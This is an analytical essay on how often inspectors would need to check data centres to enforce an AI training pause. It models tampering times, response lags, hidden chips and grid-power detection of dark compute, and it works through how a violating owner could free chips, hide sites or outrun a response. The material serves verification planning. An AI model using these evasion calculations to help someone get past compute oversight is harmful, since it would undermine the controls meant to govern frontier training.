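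Estimates for hacking skills are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. The true gap may be longer than most of these estimates. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

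These studies suggest that under normal competition, today's best closed models keep their lead for less than a year before anyone can download something comparable. The studies compare released models, so they don't measure a secret model's lead directly.

A pause that everyone else obeys makes a violation more valuable, because it largely removes competition from other developers. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that pace, other developers would need about six months to catch up with an illicit model that was seven points ahead. If an agreement stopped progress for three years, the same model could stay ahead throughout, and its owner could use it to help develop a successor.

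It would also leave defenders worse off. AISI describes the current gap as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become freely available. With an illicit model, the violator would have the stronger tool first. If the violator then published the weights, anyone could remove the safeguards and keep a copy. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

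### Stopping a run early enough

None of these remedies reliably recalls a finished model. If inspectors discover a run after it ends, governments can punish the owner, strengthen their defences and watch for further training, but it is too late to stop the model from being trained.

A finding just before the end is only slightly better, since the owner keeps a nearly finished model. Planners should decide what share of the threshold compute, φ, they are willing to let an owner complete. The longest workable interval between inspections is then

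I < F + φB − C − R

In the running example, tampering takes 30 days, and confirming a finding and stopping the run together take another 30. The two periods cancel out, so the interval must be shorter than 60φ days. Inspectors would have to visit every 30 days to limit the owner to half the run, and every six days to limit the owner to a tenth of it.

Lowering φ has the same effect on the schedule as lowering the threshold compute. Planners who have already set the threshold low enough that a model just below it would be safe can leave φ at 1, because the threshold already accounts for partial runs.

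## Testing a schedule on worked cases and keeping it current

Suppose an inspectorate visits a data centre every 30 days. It expects to take 7 days to confirm a finding, and governments expect to take another 60 to stop the training. Engineers estimate that the owner would need 30 days to tamper with the whole fleet. These figures are all assumptions, although 60 days is close to the 65 that the Iran deal allowed for restoring UN sanctions. If tampering starts just after a visit, the training stops on day 30 + 7 + 60 = 97, so the schedule works only if the owner can't finish the training before then.

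### One schedule, three cases

The training times below come from the breakout window formula, at 40% utilisation.

| Case | Tampering | Training | Owner finishes | Training stops on day 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fleet: 20,000 H100s, 10^26 FLOP | 30 days | 145 days | day 175 | 78 days early |
| Large fleet: 100,000 H100s, 10^26 FLOP | 30 days | 29 days | day 59 | 38 days late |
| Further training: 100,000 H100s, 10^24 FLOP | 30 days | 7 hours | day 30 | 67 days late |

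The schedule passes for the small fleet, because the owner would have done only 46% of the run by day 97. Training on each chip as soon as it is free would gain the owner up to 15 days, which is still not enough to finish in time. The same schedule fails for the large fleet, because the owner finishes before governments have agreed on a response.

Seven hours is too short an estimate for further training of an existing model. An ordinary data-centre network would be less efficient on such a quick run and might stretch it to 11 or 12 hours, and reinforcement learning could add a few days of waiting for the model to generate answers. Both delays are small compared with a deadline of 97 days, so the schedule can rely only on the time that tampering takes.

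Even that protection lasts much less than 30 days, because the owner doesn't need all 100,000 chips. Engineers who can tamper with the whole fleet in 30 days would free about 3,300 chips a day. They could free 9,800 chips in three days, train on them for another three and finish on day 6.

### Repairing the failures

The next table varies one part of the schedule at a time and shows how much it would have to change for the schedule to pass. It assumes the owner always frees the number of chips that gives the fastest finish.

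| Change | Large fleet, 10^26 FLOP | Further training, 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Visit more often | no interval is short enough | no interval is short enough |
| Stop the run sooner after confirming | in under 22 days | no response is fast enough |
| Make the whole fleet slower to tamper with | 81 days | 22 years |
| Limit how many chips can train together | about 33,000 | about 300 |

More frequent visits are the cheapest change. At the $25,000 a visit assumed earlier, going from monthly to weekly would cost about $1 million a year. But confirming a finding and responding to it together take 67 days, and the owner of the large fleet needs only 59, so even permanent inspectors couldn't fix this schedule on their own.

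A faster response works for the large fleet. If inspectors could halt the chips within a day of finding a suspicious seal and confirm the tampering afterward, the run would stop on day 31. A false alarm would leave 100,000 H100s idle for the seven days confirmation takes, wasting about $32 million of hardware time. Persuading governments to give inspectors that power in advance is harder. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a proposal for chips that either the United States or China could halt at any time. A remote halt may not work on a tampered chip, so someone must still be able to cut the power.

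Slowing tampering requires better enclosures. For the large fleet, the time to tamper with every chip would have to rise from 30 days to 81. This is more than the 68 days given by simple subtraction (97 − 29), because the owner would respond to slower tampering by freeing fewer chips and training for longer. Petrie and Aarne think owners would accept spending at most about 1–2% of the hardware price on enclosures, which is $50–100 million for this fleet. Nobody has shown that this spending would make tampering take 2.7 times as long, and it wouldn't help against a firmware flaw.

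The inspectorate could also require the owner to split the fleet into four separate clusters of 25,000 chips. An owner who used only one cluster would finish on day 123. However, honest owners' largest permitted jobs would take about four times as long. The split also works only if inspectors can detect new connections as well as tampered chips, because an owner who is willing to break seals will also reconnect the clusters.

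Tamper-responsive chips could fix both failures by disabling themselves when they detect tampering. But at the false-alarm rate assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would produce about 27 false alarms a day. Chips with built-in protection are also unlikely to be widespread before the 2030s.

For further training, the inspectorate needs several changes at once. Suppose resident inspectors check chips every day and can have the power cut within another day. After one day of tampering, 3.3% of the fleet shows marks, and 68 random checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one marked chip. If they find one, the run stops on day 2, while the owner needs at least four days to finish it, even when training on each chip as soon as it is free. At 1,000 checks per inspector per year, the daily checks take about 25 inspectors for one site. This schedule still relies on engineers having to open the chips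 one by one, because an owner who could free the whole fleet through its firmware in an hour would finish the run the same day.

### Which input matters most

The next table doubles or halves each input. Every change shown is worse for inspectors in the case of the small fleet, which passes, and better for them in the case of the large fleet, which fails. The number of chips tampered with per day stays the same unless the table changes it.

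| Input changed twofold | Small fleet, change for the worse | Large fleet, change for the better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 days to spare | 38 days late |
| Time to confirm | 71 to spare | 35 late |
| Tampering speed | 63 to spare | 14 late |
| Inspection interval | 48 to spare | 23 late |
| Number of connected chips | 35 to spare | 24 late |
| Response lag | 18 to spare | 8 late |
| Threshold compute | 5 to spare | 9 late |

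The response lag and the threshold matter most in both cases. For the large fleet, no single twofold improvement is enough to make the schedule work, but visiting every 15 days and responding in 30 days would be, with a week to spare.

The threshold is more likely than the response lag to be badly wrong, since published proposals for a ban differ by a factor of 1,000. Governments have much more control over the lag, since they can agree before a crisis on who may switch off the chips. A planner with limited time should therefore work on the response first and test every schedule against a threshold ten times lower. The small fleet fails that test, because at 10^25 FLOP its owner would finish on about day 42.

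### How fast a schedule goes out of date

The breakout window shrinks as fleets grow and training methods improve. If an owner's computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year and the compute needed falls threefold, a 90-day window shrinks by a factor of 7.5, to 12 days.

Both rates are too low for late 2026. Epoch AI's 2.5-fold figure measures growth in quarterly sales of computing power, whereas the total stock was on course to triple in 2026. The other rate, threefold, is older than the sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues. At the newer rates, 90 days shrink to five days.

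Some owners' computing capacity is growing faster than the total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI also estimates that chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year. If the price of computing falls at the same rate, Anthropic's capacity is growing about sixfold a year, and a 90-day window for its chips would shrink to two and a half days in two years.

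The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the true rate could be tenfold a year or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost another factor of ten.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls 16-fold to 60-fold per year, based on the models that reached each level with the least compute. This measure is close to a violator's situation, since a violator may only want to match an existing model. But developers may have tuned some of these record-setting models to do well on the tests, so the top of the range is probably too high. Cautious planners could use 16-fold.

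The last column of the next table shows how long the original schedule would keep working for the small fleet. If g is the growth in computing power multiplied by the yearly reduction in compute needed, the time in years is

t = ln(B / (I + C + R − F)) / ln(g)

With the figures above, the fraction is 145 / 67. This assumes the owner replaces old chips with the same number of faster ones, so tampering still takes 30 days.

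| Owner's computing power grows | Compute needed falls | 90-day window after a year | Small fleet's schedule fails after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 12 days | 4.6 months |
| 3 times | 6 times | 5 days | 3.2 months |
| 3 times | 16 times | 1.9 days | 2.4 months |
| 3 times | 60 times | 12 hours | 1.8 months |
| not at all | 6 times | 15 days | 5.2 months |
| 3 times | not at all | 30 days | 8.4 months |
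| 1.09 times | 1.5 times | 55 days | 19 months |

At current rates, a schedule that starts with 78 days to spare fails after about three months, so an agency that revises its schedule once a year must base it on the conditions expected at the end of that year. By then, the owner of the small fleet could finish in about 31 days. Weekly visits, with 7 days to confirm and 14 to respond, would add up to 28 days, leaving about 3 days to spare.

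Some developments should prompt a revision before the year is over, such as a new generation of chips, a leaked training method, a successful laboratory attack on the safeguard or evidence that research is speeding up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports a rough estimate by METR that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year ago. If algorithmic progress also doubled in speed, a sixfold yearly reduction would become 36-fold, and the 90-day window would shrink to 20 hours. That is a worst case, since a company can develop models faster without its training methods improving at the same rate.

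### Freezing chips or research

An agreement could slow this ageing by freezing either the number of chips or research on algorithms. In the table, freezing research does more because algorithms are improving faster than fleets are growing. It leaves 30 days of the 90-day window after a year, compared with 15 for freezing chips.

A freeze on chips is easier to check than a freeze on research. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could watch those factories or halt production. Researchers, by contrast, can test ideas on small clusters that no inspector visits, and a method that works can leak to a hidden project in a way that chips can't.

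Freezing chips might also slow research, which needs compute for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model AI progress on the assumption that investment in compute leads to better algorithms. If that is right, the sixfold rate would fall once fleets stopped growing, and the window would shrink more slowly than the table shows. Their model also assumes that AI systems cannot improve the algorithms by themselves without more chips, a possibility that worries many planners.

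A research freeze might also work unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to one change, the switch from an older design to the transformer. If future gains are as concentrated, a breakout window could stay almost constant for years and then shrink suddenly when one team finds a new design. Epoch AI suggests that most of the progress may instead have come from better training data. A ban on algorithm research wouldn't stop those gains unless it also covered collecting and producing data.

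Neither freeze is likely to be complete. The last row of the table uses the rates Rahman assumes under a strict agreement, with algorithms still improving by 50% a year. Even at those rates, the small fleet's schedule would last only about a year and a half.

### Chips that inspectors never see

The three cases count only chips that inspectors can visit. An owner who also has hidden chips can start training on them before tampering with any inspected ones, then add the tampered chips to the same run. Suppose the owner of the small fleet has another 10,000 H100s at a secret site. If these chips train for 58 days before the tampering begins and then continue alongside the tampered chips, the run reaches 10^26 FLOP on day 97. This uses up the whole 78-day margin, assuming that training across two sites loses little efficiency.

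Planners can allow for this by subtracting the hidden training from the threshold before they calculate the breakout window:

X′ = X − H × a × u × t

H is the number of hidden chips, t is how long they could have been training, and a and u are the speed and utilisation of each chip, as before. When X′ reaches zero, the owner doesn't need any of the inspected chips. Over a year, that takes about 7,900 hidden H100s for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and about 79 for 10^24.

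The number of chips outside inspectors' reach could easily be larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary data centres that owners would have to declare under an agreement, but the estimate shows how many chips can be missing from existing records.

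Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China agreement, is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project expects the two governments to be able to find 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% of July's world stock would still be about 660,000 H100-equivalents, more than 80 times the 7,900 above. The project calculates that a hidden programme would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That figure covers a long research effort, so, like Gan's catch-up times, it can't replace the breakout window. By the formula, 660,000 connected H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in less than five days.

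Connecting that many chips in secret would be very hard. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The sea floor doesn't look like a good alternative. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed underwater capsules. They found power and cooling manageable. But a large cluster needs people to reseat connectors and replace failed links, and with current designs a ship must raise the whole capsule before anyone can make repairs. They expect a violator to prefer an underground site or a disguised building on land.

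A violator could instead spread the chips over many small sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) studied how a government could use electricity data to find such sites in the United States. Sixteen H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 homes. A site with its own meter would stand out, because most businesses use far less power when they are closed. BC Hydro, an electricity company in British Columbia, used similar data to cut power theft by over 80%. Most of the theft was by cannabis growers with loads of about this size.

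A violator could hide the chips at a larger business whose power use would mask theirs. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites use enough power to conceal 16 H100s, and calculates how many random visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years. The last row of the table repeats this calculation for two hidden sites, which Rahman calculates are enough for 10^24 FLOP.

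| Hidden run, finished in two years | Sites with 16 H100s each | Random visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | about 91,000 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Random visits are therefore a realistic way to find a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, but not one of 10^24 FLOP. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every hidden site they enter, that the chips draw their power from the grid, and that the electricity data have not been falsified. The last assumption may hold when a government searches for a private group, but it fails when the government itself is hiding the chips, since it can also alter the meter readings.

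Rahman estimated that 10^26 FLOP would take 4,706 sites, while Parshall estimated 131. Parshall gives each site an internet connection ten times as fast, modifies Rahman's simulator and, for the 131-site estimate, lets the violator install as much memory as the model needs. Fewer sites are harder to find, so rules that force a violator to use more sites help inspectors. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds such a rule to its draft agreement. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. By Parshall's figures, a violator who stayed within this limit would need 298 sites for 10^26 FLOP, and the number of visits would fall from 2,649 to 1,172 a year.

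MIRI also expects technicians at the hidden sites to inform on the project. This is plausible for a network of thousands of sites, but Parshall estimates that one or two full-time technicians could maintain 130 sites. Electricians and staff at the host businesses might also notice something, though they may not recognize it.

A two-year run leaves time for a slow response. If confirming the discovery and stopping the run take 67 days, inspectors have to find the first site about two months before the run would end, which raises the number of visits by only a tenth. But the other sites may be able to continue without the first, so inspectors should trace its connections and search the suspected sites at the same time. For hidden chips, the response lag lasts until inspectors have closed enough sites to keep the rest from reaching the threshold.
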